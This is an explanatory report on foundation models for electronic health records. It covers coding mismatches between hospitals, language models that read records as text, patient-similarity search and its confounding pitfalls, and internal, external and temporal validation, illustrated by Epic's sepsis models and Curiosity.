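One baseline for predicting a laboratory result is the patient's most recent value for the same test, which requires no training. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) uses this baseline and cites earlier work in which it beat both EHR foundation models and the chatbot model GPT-4o. By contrast, *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) describes two foundation models that predicted cancer risk three years ahead better than boosted trees did one year ahead. Both models did better on Columbia's records than on those of All of Us, a national American research programme.

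There is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed when a hospital has up to about a hundred cases. With thousands of cases, the benefit depends on the outcome being predicted and on how much effort goes into the simple model used for comparison. In Pollet and McDermott's comparison, boosted trees using a wide table that covered the whole record beat every pretrained network. A hospital with plentiful labels should therefore build a tuned tree model first and adopt the foundation model only if it does better.

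### Hospitals that code the same event differently

A shared model can use only the events in its fixed vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues count 768 codes for diabetes other than type 1 in SNOMED CT, a coding system with more than 360,000 active codes, so two hospitals can correctly record the same disease without using any of the same codes. In the Toronto and Boston study, the Stanford model processed 51% fewer events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston than the locally pretrained models, because local codes were missing from its vocabulary.

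Two common formats reduce the work of moving a model between hospitals. The OMOP Common Data Model gives hospitals standard tables and a standard vocabulary to translate their local codes into. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) stores a record as a list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and, where relevant, a value. A hospital that uses both can run another institution's software without rewriting it for its own database.

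The formats don't guarantee that the codes match. MEDS accepts whatever codes a hospital supplies, and in OMOP somebody still has to translate each local code and choose how much detail to keep. In their later study of tokenization, Guo and colleagues converted both hospitals' data to OMOP vocabularies and then to MEDS, but most Boston events still had no matching token. A format also can't add information that a hospital never recorded, or change when its doctors order tests.

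Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, applied the frozen Stanford model to 81,371 admissions at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. If a code was missing from the model's vocabulary, their program looked for an equivalent or more general code, up to three steps away. It found a match for 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedures, 69% of laboratory measurements and 36% of drugs. A match can still lose detail, because a broad parent code may replace a specific one.

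Nicora and colleagues used the representations to predict length of stay. Their best model had an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for, here on a logarithmic scale) of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model using code counts. A typical error was 3.0 days, compared with 3.1 or 3.2. Models using counts did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology. The counts model could use only those codes from earlier admissions that remained after translation into the Stanford vocabulary, whereas an ordinary local model would not have this restriction. Nicora and colleagues consider the errors too large for clinical use.

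Developers can add missing codes to the model's vocabulary, but the model then has to learn each one from local data. Pang and colleagues added more than 5,000 Stanford codes before fine-tuning. They left these codes out when they tested the frozen model, which may partly explain its lower score on EHRSHOT.

### Replacing codes with words

Another way to handle mismatched vocabularies is to write out each code's description in English and use a language model whose training text already included many of the words. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* takes this approach with general-purpose models on the EHRSHOT tasks. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, these models often match or exceed the performance of specialised models such as CLMBR.

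In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the words. They converted MIMIC-IV records into text that gave each event's description, numerical value and time since the previous event. They then continued pretraining Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on this text and fine-tuned it to predict four outcomes, using LoRA at both stages. The table shows AUROC.

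| Model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Transformer trained on codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.708 |
| Stanford model, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Mistral-7B with codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
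| Mistral-7B with words | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

Mistral scored highest on every task when it was given medical events described in words. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with new code tokens that had no prior meaning, AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. Performance also fell substantially when they kept the descriptions but attached them to the wrong events. The model was therefore using the meanings of the descriptions, and its size alone does not explain its performance.

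The fall of 0.115 overstates what a hospital would gain by switching from codes to words, because a much smaller transformer trained on codes scored 0.866. The larger language model using words outscored that transformer by 0.010 to 0.021 across the four tasks. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters did worse than the transformer on all four, even with words. Asking Mistral for a prediction without training it on records gave AUROCs of only 0.528 to 0.627.

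The other models also had less information than Mistral. The boosted trees received counts without test values, and Mistral's scores fell when values were removed from its text. The Stanford model could process only 496 tokens of history, and the mapping to its vocabulary covered 79.4% of events. The fine-tuned Stanford model still outscored the trees on all four tasks, while the frozen version scored below them on two.

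Processing records as text takes more computing than processing them as codes. Mistral needed about 111 processor-hours of training to predict deaths in intensive care, and each prediction took 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.009 for the code-based transformer. That delay would hardly matter for one patient on admission. Text also allowed Gupta and colleagues to use British general practice records containing more than 241,000 different codes, even though they found no mapping from those codes to the Stanford vocabulary. However, they trained separately on each dataset and have not yet tested whether a model adapted to text from one health system works in another.

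### Testing the adapted model

Adaptation can change a model so much that tests of the original no longer apply. Mataraso and colleagues listed the 50 items to which their generally pretrained model gave the most attention, before and after fine-tuning it to predict heart problems, and the two lists had no item in common. Attention is an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction, but the fine-tuned model was clearly processing records differently. A hospital therefore needs to test the version it will use rather than rely on the developer's published accuracy. Continued pretraining changes the representation for every task, so the hospital has to refit and retest each classifier that depends on it.

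Pretraining reduces the number of cases needed for training but not the number needed for testing. In Toronto, the 95% interval for the trees' AUROC on low sodium ran from 0.579 to 0.957, or from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. If an alarm catches 80% of cases, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way in a test with 14 cases, and about 8 in a test with 100. A small hospital that fine-tunes a model on its few cases must hold some of them out for testing, and may need several years of new patients, or partner hospitals with similar records, to find out whether the adapted model works.

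## Finding similar patients

The representation that a hospital feeds into a classifier can also help a doctor find past patients with similar histories and look up what happened to them. This is called patient matching, but the term has other uses. Health systems also use it for linking files that belong to the same person, as Epic does when it combines records from several hospitals in Cosmos. Linking depends on identifiers rather than medical resemblance, since two strangers with the same disease can have nearly identical records. Researchers also match patients to clinical trials, or treated patients to untreated ones to form a comparison group. A pretrained model could help with any task that depends on medical resemblance.

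### Turning records into vectors

To build a search, developers pick a comparable moment in each past patient's record, such as the first prescription for high blood pressure. The model converts the events before that moment into a representation, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The developers store later events separately, because including them in the vector would match patients partly on their outcomes, which nobody yet knows for the new patient.

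Software then compares the new patient's vector *u* with each stored vector *v*, often by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ u<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ v<sub>i</sub>²)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With vectors of two numbers, a new patient at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to a past patient at (4, 3) and 0.6 to one at (5, 0). The similarity to a patient at (6, 8) is 1, because the measure ignores the length of the vectors. The software sorts the past patients by similarity and returns the 100 most similar, or however many the doctor wants.

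The same calculation can help recruit patients for trials. In *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling for Scalable Patient-Trial Matching* (2026), a language model trained on biomedical text converts patients' notes and a trial's entry criteria into vectors, and software picks the four notes closest to each criterion. A person or program still has to read the notes to decide whether a patient is eligible, because a note describing heart failure may be very close to a criterion that excludes people with heart failure.

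The older alternative is to match patients on features that people choose, such as age, diagnoses and current drugs. Developers can give some features more weight than others, and *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (2026) describes a way to learn the weights for cosine similarity from data. A doctor can check a match by looking at the chosen features, but usually can't interpret the individual numbers in a learned vector.

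Representing each patient as a single vector also means using the same measure of similarity for every question. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) gives the example of a 75-year-old on diuretics, for whom the past patients most informative about the risk of sudden kidney injury may not be the most informative about heart failure. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* reviews some earlier work in which researchers learned a separate similarity measure for each disease. Zheng proposes training models to return a named group of patients along with its outcomes, so that clinicians can inspect the group and remove patients who don't belong.

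It is also unclear how much similar patients add to a prediction. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The model received each patient's discharge summary, either alone or after the summaries and outcomes of five other patients. These five were either the nearest neighbours by vector similarity or chosen at random.

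Across 11 types of cancer in MIMIC-IV, average AUROC was 0.858 with the patient's own summary alone, 0.818 with similar patients added and 0.809 with random ones added. With a better method of making vectors, AUROC was 0.021 higher with similar patients than with random ones, but still 0.019 lower than with the summary alone. Accuracy, however, rose from 75.1% with the summary alone to 82.8% with similar patients and 82.7% with random ones, because the model had been predicting death too often and examples of either kind made it do so less. Zhan and colleagues worked with text, so vectors made from coded records might do better. But a developer who measures only accuracy, and doesn't test random patients, could credit similarity with an improvement that random patients would also have produced.

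### From the green button to Epic's tools

Since the 1970s, doctors have tried to consult the records of similar patients. *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (Longhurst, Harrington and Shah, 2014) proposed adding a button to health record software for this purpose. When no trial answered a doctor's question, the button would show how similar patients had fared. The button was also meant to help identify which questions most needed a randomised trial, and hospitals could then run those trials through the same software.

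Some of the same researchers later set up a consultation service at Stanford, staffed by a doctor trained in informatics, a data specialist and a data scientist. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued that experts should stay involved because the records are incomplete and the statistical methods have limits. They estimated that answering 15 to 20 complex questions a week would cost about $600,000 a year, or $550 per question.

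Epic has since built two tools that give doctors information about similar patients directly. Look-Alikes is for rare diseases and puzzling combinations of symptoms. A doctor enters the patient's symptoms, allergies and demographic details, and the tool searches Cosmos for doctors who have treated similar patients, according to Allegheny Health Network's *AHN Becomes First Health Network in Western Pennsylvania* (2024). The doctors can then contact each other and compare notes. In 2024 the tool covered symptoms of 37 rare diseases, such as Friedreich ataxia, which damages the nervous system. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's chief executive said in August 2026 that Look-Alikes had been used 25,000 times in the past year, which is about 70 times a day across all the hospitals that use it.

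Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient is closer to the green button. It shows how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering, and is live at nearly 60 organisations. Epic chose high blood pressure for the first pilot. In Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, an Epic informatics director said the tool would take account of a patient's age, other illnesses and previous treatments.

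Both tools therefore appear to match patients on chosen features. Epic says on its *Cosmos* page that doctors use "attributes from the patient in front of them", and none of these descriptions mentions a foundation model. Waxler and colleagues list both tools among Epic's existing uses of Cosmos and present Curiosity as new. No deployed tool described here is known to find similar patients with a foundation model.

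Neither tool appears to have a published evaluation of its effect on care. Usage counts don't show how many patients received a diagnosis sooner or a better drug. There is also little evidence about similar services. In *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, most of the clinicians surveyed wanted access to a consultation service, but the researchers had not yet measured its effect on doctors' decisions.

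### Two equally good drugs

Choosing treatments this way can mislead because doctors don't prescribe at random. Suppose two drugs, A and B, are equally good. With either one, 5% of patients with mild disease and 30% of those with severe disease die. Doctors believe drug B is stronger, so they mostly reserve it for severe cases.

| | Mild: patients | Mild: deaths | Severe: patients | Severe: deaths | Deaths overall |
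|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 10% |
| Drug B | 20 | 1 | 80 | 24 | 25% |

Drug A looks far better, with 10% deaths against 25%, although switching drugs would not save anyone. This error is called confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing a drug (the indication) also affects the outcome. A larger database doesn't correct it, since ten million patients in the same proportions would give the same two percentages with more apparent certainty. Simulation doesn't correct it either, because if the records contain no information about severity, a model that has learned the data perfectly will simulate 10% deaths after drug A and 25% after drug B.

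Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, gave the case for Best Care Choices in WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*. Doctors would look at what happened over several years to patients like theirs, see which drug led to the fewest strokes or heart attacks, and "maybe we'll pick that medication instead". Applied to the two drugs above, the argument has four premises:

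1. The database contains many patients who resemble this one.
2. Among them, a smaller share of those who took drug A died.
3. Apart from the drug, the patients who took A had the same risk of death as those who took B.
4. This patient would respond to the drugs as they did.

It concludes that this patient should take drug A. That conclusion depends on a premise Lindemann didn't state, that the two groups had equal risks. The premise is false in the example, because 80 of the patients on drug B had severe disease, compared with 20 of those on drug A. Past patients can all resemble the new patient in age, diagnosis and previous drugs but differ from each other in the one respect that guided the doctor's choice.

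If the search had matched exactly on severity, it would have returned only mild or only severe cases, and the difference between the drugs would have disappeared. Searching with a learned vector doesn't guarantee a match on severity, because the vector may give severity little weight relative to the rest of the record and can't include a judgement that the doctor never recorded.

Records of similar patients are more reliable for predicting outcomes than for choosing treatments. Gombar and colleagues describe a doctor who wanted to know whether a slightly raised level of free light chains (antibody fragments in the blood) was a warning sign of cancer. The service compared 760 patients with raised levels to 1,012 with normal levels and found that blood cancers were more common in those with raised levels. This finding is useful even if the light chains don't cause the cancer, because the doctor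 only wants to know which patients to monitor.

### Adjustment and trial emulation

Statisticians can correct for differences between groups, commonly by using the propensity score, which is the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives a particular treatment. In the example, the probability of receiving drug A is 80% for mild cases and 20% for severe ones. Researchers can pair patients who have the same score but took different drugs, or they can weight each patient by dividing by the probability of the treatment that patient received. With weighting, drug A's deaths count as 4/0.8 + 6/0.2 = 35 among a weighted total of 200 patients, and drug B's count as 1/0.2 + 24/0.8 = 35 among the same total. The weighted death rate is therefore 17.5% for both drugs, which removes the false difference between them.

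This works because the data record severity perfectly. Suppose instead that only half of the severe patients on each drug have a code for severity. The same adjustment then gives death rates of 13.3% for drug A and 23.8% for drug B. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to about 10, but a doctor would still wrongly prefer drug A. In a 2023 brochure, Epic promised to show "what's worked best for similar patients", but it does not explain in its overviews of Best Care Choices whether or how the tool adjusts for doctors' reasons for choosing a drug.

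Trial emulation is a more disciplined way to use the same records. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would like to run: who could enter, which treatments they would compare and when follow-up would start. They then select and analyse records to imitate that trial as closely as possible. This prevents some errors that adjustment alone can miss. For example, if researchers compare people who took a drug for at least six months with people who never took it, nobody in the first group can have died in the first six months, so even a useless drug will seem to prolong life. An emulated trial avoids this by starting follow-up for both groups when the doctor chooses the treatment.

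But an emulated trial still has no random assignment, so it also depends on the record containing the reasons for each treatment choice. A randomised trial doesn't depend on those records, because random assignment would give each group about as many severe cases as the other, whether or not anyone recorded severity. The 2014 proposal to use the green button to choose questions for randomisation therefore deals with confounding better than the button's display of past outcomes does.

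### Diseases too rare for a trial

Many rare diseases have no trial and little prospect of one, so without similar patients, clinicians may have only a few published case reports to draw on. Allegheny Health Network cites an average of 4.8 years from the start of a rare disease to an accurate diagnosis. Finding similar patients can shorten that time, and it doesn't require comparing treatments. SHEPHERD, a research model from Zitnik Lab's *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*, uses a patient's symptoms and signs to search for others with the same disease or causal gene.

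Look-Alikes also has an advantage over a table of outcomes for treatment questions, because it puts the doctor in touch with a colleague who can explain why they chose a drug and what made them stop it. Codes usually lack this information. Confounding remains, and a handful of patients can mislead by chance, but a doctor with no better evidence may reasonably act on a colleague's experience. These matches are valuable because they are rare, but rarity also makes a de-identified record easier to trace to a person.

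### Illness or hospital habits

Even for diagnosis and prognosis, similar vectors are useful only if they reflect similar illness. Two patients' vectors might be similar only because their hospitals order the same routine tests. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the presence and timing of a test order predicted three-year survival for most common laboratory tests, whatever the result. Removing the orders and leaving only the results doesn't remove this information, because a result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Filling each gap with a code such as −1 also records the decision not to test.

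Models of medical images give some reason for concern. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that vectors from BrainLM, a brain-scan model, reflected differences between sites and scanners more strongly than diagnoses in every dataset tested. Health records may behave differently, but developers could run a similar check on them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to predict which medical centre an image came from, using its three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. With health records, developers would have to compare patients of similar age with the same diagnosis, because patients at a children's hospital, for example, would otherwise be neighbours for good medical reasons.

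However, comparing hospitals can't fully separate illness from habit. Suppose two hospitals have patients with identical vectors, and the death rates for mild and severe disease are again 5% and 30% at both. At one hospital, 60% of these patients have severe disease, so the overall death rate is 20%. At the other, 20% have severe disease, so the overall rate is 10%. A researcher who saw only the vectors and the deaths might conclude that the disease behaves differently in the two places, although only the share of severe cases differs. In their own worked example, Shahin and colleagues obtain a gap of 9.6 percentage points with the same biology at both hospitals.

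They prove that whenever this kind of gap appears between hospitals with the same biology, a model in which the biology differs could produce exactly the same data. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove that the biology is the same either, because differences in patients and in biology can cancel out. More records of the same kind would not help, but tests performed on every patient could, because who gets tested would not depend on whom a doctor suspects is ill. If illness is either present or absent, two such tests with independent errors can show whether the biology is the same, provided that the hospitals differ in the share of their patients who are ill.

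## Validation in other hospitals, later years and patient subgroups

A model that has learned hospitals' practices along with their patients' illnesses may perform well in those hospitals and badly elsewhere. Finding out requires testing it on other patients. The word "validated" can refer to any of the tests below.

| Validation | Patients in the test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | People held out from the database that supplied the training data | Whether the model has fitted its training patients too closely |
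| Temporal | People treated after the training period | Whether accuracy falls as diseases, drugs and coding change |
| External | People from institutions that contributed nothing to training | Whether accuracy depends on the habits of the training hospitals |
| Local | Recent patients of the hospital that plans to use the model | Whether the predicted risks and alarm thresholds suit that hospital |
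| Prospective | People as they arrive, with predictions fixed before the outcomes are known | Whether the model works on live data, with its delays and gaps |

A single test can fit several rows. If a hospital that contributed to the training data runs the model on next month's admissions, the test is local, temporal and prospective, but not external. A prospective test can also be silent, meaning the software stores its predictions without showing them to staff, so the predictions can't change patients' care and therefore the outcomes that researchers later use to judge the model.

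### Internal tests of Curiosity

Waxler and colleagues tested the first Curiosity model only internally. They randomly assigned about 90% of eligible patients to training and 10% to testing, so the same health systems supplied both groups. These results can't show how Curiosity would perform at an unfamiliar hospital, because the model had already learned how those health systems assign codes and order tests. The researchers left prospective studies and tests on later years and patient subgroups to future work.

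Nagarathnam and colleagues split patients in the same way for Curiosity-0826-4B, with 172 million for training and 19.1 million for testing. Their mortality tests start from encounters in 2022 and 2023, but the training records run until April 2025, so the model had already learned from other patients' care during and after the test period. The test on emergency patients with abdominal pain was also internal, because all 3,000 patients came from Cosmos.

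The newer study does add results by age. The table shows AUROC, with disease events predicted over two years. A dash marks age groups where events were too rare to test.

| Age | Readmission within 30 days | Asthma attack | Sickle cell crisis | New asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | – | – | – |
| 28 days to 12 months | 0.788 | – | – | – |
| 13 to 23 months | 0.818 | – | – | – |
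| 2 to 5 years | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
| 6 to 11 years | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.820 | 0.783 |
| 12 to 17 years | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.742 |
| Adults | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.915 | 0.769 |

Asthma predictions were about as good in children as in adults. Predictions of sickle cell crisis, in which misshapen red blood cells block small blood vessels, were worse in children, and the confidence intervals for the two groups did not overlap. The model may have learned less about the disease in children, or children with the disease may be harder to rank by risk because their records are more alike. AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations. The low score for newborns is less surprising, since their records cover only a few days or weeks.

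The average error in predicted length of stay was largest for infants aged 28 days to 12 months, at 3.8 days compared with 2.8 days for adults. Among stays shorter than 14 days, both groups had an average error of 1.6 days, so the difference comes from infants who stayed 14 days or longer.

Nagarathnam and colleagues broke down their results by age but by no other patient characteristic. Their test set includes 2.7 million Black patients and 197,000 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, enough to compare racial groups, at least for common outcomes. They write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible", and call for prospective tests in new settings and periods and calibration checks at each site and in important patient groups.

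According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's chief executive said in August 2026 that twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity, which is due for release in March 2027. Epic offers tools built on Cosmos only to health systems that contribute data, so the twenty probably contributed data, which would make their tests local rather than external. These tests can still provide much of the missing evidence if they use patients treated after April 2025 and report each organisation's results separately.

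### Epic's first sepsis model

One widely used Epic model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, did badly in outside tests. It was a logistic regression for a single outcome, not a foundation model. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. No independent validation appeared until 2021, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

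In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to the NHLBI, a US government research institute. About 6,900 stays therefore had an alert, and 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

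In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two scores. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. An internal test can't detect this kind of problem, because it uses the same definition as the training.

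Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had not tuned the model the way a hospital would before using it. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

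The AUROC covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain it, though it affects the number of alerts. Raising the threshold would have cut false alarms but found none of the 67% of sepsis cases that the model missed. The 183 patients might have benefited, but they make up only 7% of the sepsis cases, and about 38 times as many stays had an alert.

Later research suggested that the model relied partly on doctors' suspicions. HealthITAnalytics describes a study in which its accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

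Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs for the same model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common.

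### The rebuilt sepsis model

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It adopted an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients.

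*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model at four health systems as patients arrived, over 227,091 encounters. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which alerts caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Patients with an alert who developed sepsis |
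|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. Epic had changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data, so the study can't show which change helped most. All four health systems had also trained the new version on their own patients, so Wong and colleagues can't say how it would perform without local training.

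Even after local training, no single threshold would have suited every site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. The two sites with the lowest scores are specialist centres, where a larger share of sepsis begins during the hospital stay.

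The headline scores also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises against using the model in the first hour until a blood count is available.

Clinicians could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infections partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that leads a doctor to order them can make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests this effect was small.

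In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a silent test of a model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. They had trained the model locally on patients from the year before. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's and 0.85 under the CDC's. The patients and predictions were the same each time, so the 0.09 difference between the highest and lowest values came from the definition alone.

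Hospitals have been slow to replace the old model. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, over 100 organisations still used it, while 95 used the new one. Curiosity has a different design and a far larger training set than either model, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate it will be. But Epic supplies all three models to many of the same hospitals, and a hospital that relied on Epic's internal score for the old model would have expected far better predictions than Michigan got.

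### Accuracy lost in other institutions and later years

Few foundation models for health records have been tested this thoroughly. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that simulate how patients change over time and found that most studies used past records, covered a single task or had not reached clinical use.

Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history, is one of the exceptions. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports training it on 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research study, and testing it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. Local training therefore could not have hidden a mismatch between the two countries, whereas it might have hidden one in the tests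 of the new sepsis model.

*Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how much a model's performance drops at other institutions with how much it drops in later years. The team pretrained a model called ReClaim on insurance claims, the bills that providers send to insurers, for more than 200 million people from 2008 to 2022. They then trained it further on labelled examples of new disease, so its predictions were not zero-shot. They compared ReClaim with Delphi and with separate boosted trees for each disease. The table shows average AUROC for diseases that began at least a year after the prediction.

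| Test data | ReClaim | Delphi | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of held-out people, 2008–2022 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| Claims from 2023 onward | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 |
| Stanford hospital records (EHRSHOT) | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 |
| Yale New Haven Health records | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

On the same diseases, ReClaim's score was 0.028 lower on Stanford's records than on claims, and 0.059 lower on Yale's. Its lead over Delphi shrank from 0.062 on claims to 0.020 at Yale. Delphi uses mainly diagnoses, while ReClaim also uses procedures, drugs and costs, which may vary more between data sources.

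Ma and colleagues point out that diseases were on average 2.95 times as common in the Stanford data as in the claims, and 1.49 times as common at Yale. Hospital patients are sicker and so harder to rank by risk, which may explain some of the drop in AUROC. The difference in prevalence matters more for calibration, because risks learned from insured people in general will tend to be too low for hospital patients.

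ReClaim's performance fell by about 0.077 when it was tested on later years, more than it fell with either change of institution. The loss is approximate because the sets of diseases differed slightly. By the definitions above this test was temporal, since it was run on past records, although Ma and colleagues call it prospective.

The boosted trees fell to 0.504, no better than guessing. This collapse in disease prediction may have more to do with how the researchers built those particular trees than with drift, the gradual change in patients, care and coding after training ends. Medicine did not change so much in 2023 that a patient's history lost all its value. Ma and colleagues also used boosted trees to forecast healthcare costs, and the share of variation explained rose from 0.28 in the earlier period to 0.34 in the later one. ReClaim and Delphi both kept a useful level of accuracy,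 which is better evidence that pretraining protects against drift than the comparison with the trees.

### Whether 300 health systems are enough

None of the tests in the last table used Curiosity, whose training data came from far more hospitals than Stanford's or Yale's. Cosmos covered 310 health systems at the time of the first study, and one could argue that this makes external validation unnecessary:

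1. All hospitals that will use Curiosity have the same software as those that supplied its training data.
2. The training hospitals cover the whole range of medical practice in the country.
3. Their records contain the care that patients receive.
4. Patients, treatments and coding will be the same when hospitals use the model as they were in the training data.

If all this is true, a hospital can expect the score that Curiosity achieved on held-out patients.

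Because Curiosity's users share the same software, they will not have the mismatched vocabularies that caused the Stanford model to lose half of its events in Toronto. But hospitals with the same software can have different patients and practices, as the sepsis thresholds of 14 to 37 show. Curiosity was trained on data from about a hundred times as many health systems as the first sepsis model, so its training data is much more likely to include hospitals similar to any given user's. An average across all hospitals can still hide poor performance at some of them.

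Pooling hospitals can raise a model's AUROC above its value at any one of them. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and 20% are readmitted at the first and 5% at the second. A model can identify the hospital from the tests ordered, but can't separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients within it. It therefore assigns one risk to everyone at the first hospital and a lower one to everyone at the second. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each hospital but 0.67 for the two combined.

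The claim about national practice is plausible for American hospitals. Waxler and colleagues describe the American patients in Cosmos as largely representative of the US census, but that comparison doesn't cover how doctors treat them. The database also includes health systems in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, but American patients dominate the average, so hospitals in those countries can learn little from it about what to expect.

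Care outside the network is a bigger problem because it is missing from both the training data and the test data. If 12% of a hospital's patients are readmitted somewhere within 30 days, but a quarter of them go to hospitals outside Cosmos, the recorded rate will be 9%. A model that predicts 9% will look perfectly calibrated in an internal test, even though the true rate is 12%. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the error. Insurance claims could, because they include a person's care from different providers for as long as that person's insurance lasts.

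The weakest assumption is that nothing changes over time. Including many hospitals does not protect against drift, because a new drug or a pandemic affects all of them at once. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a surge in sepsis alerts across those hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the new sepsis model, but they followed it for less than six months. Curiosity-0826-4B's training data end almost two years before its planned release, so the model will already be out of date when first used unless Epic retrains it.

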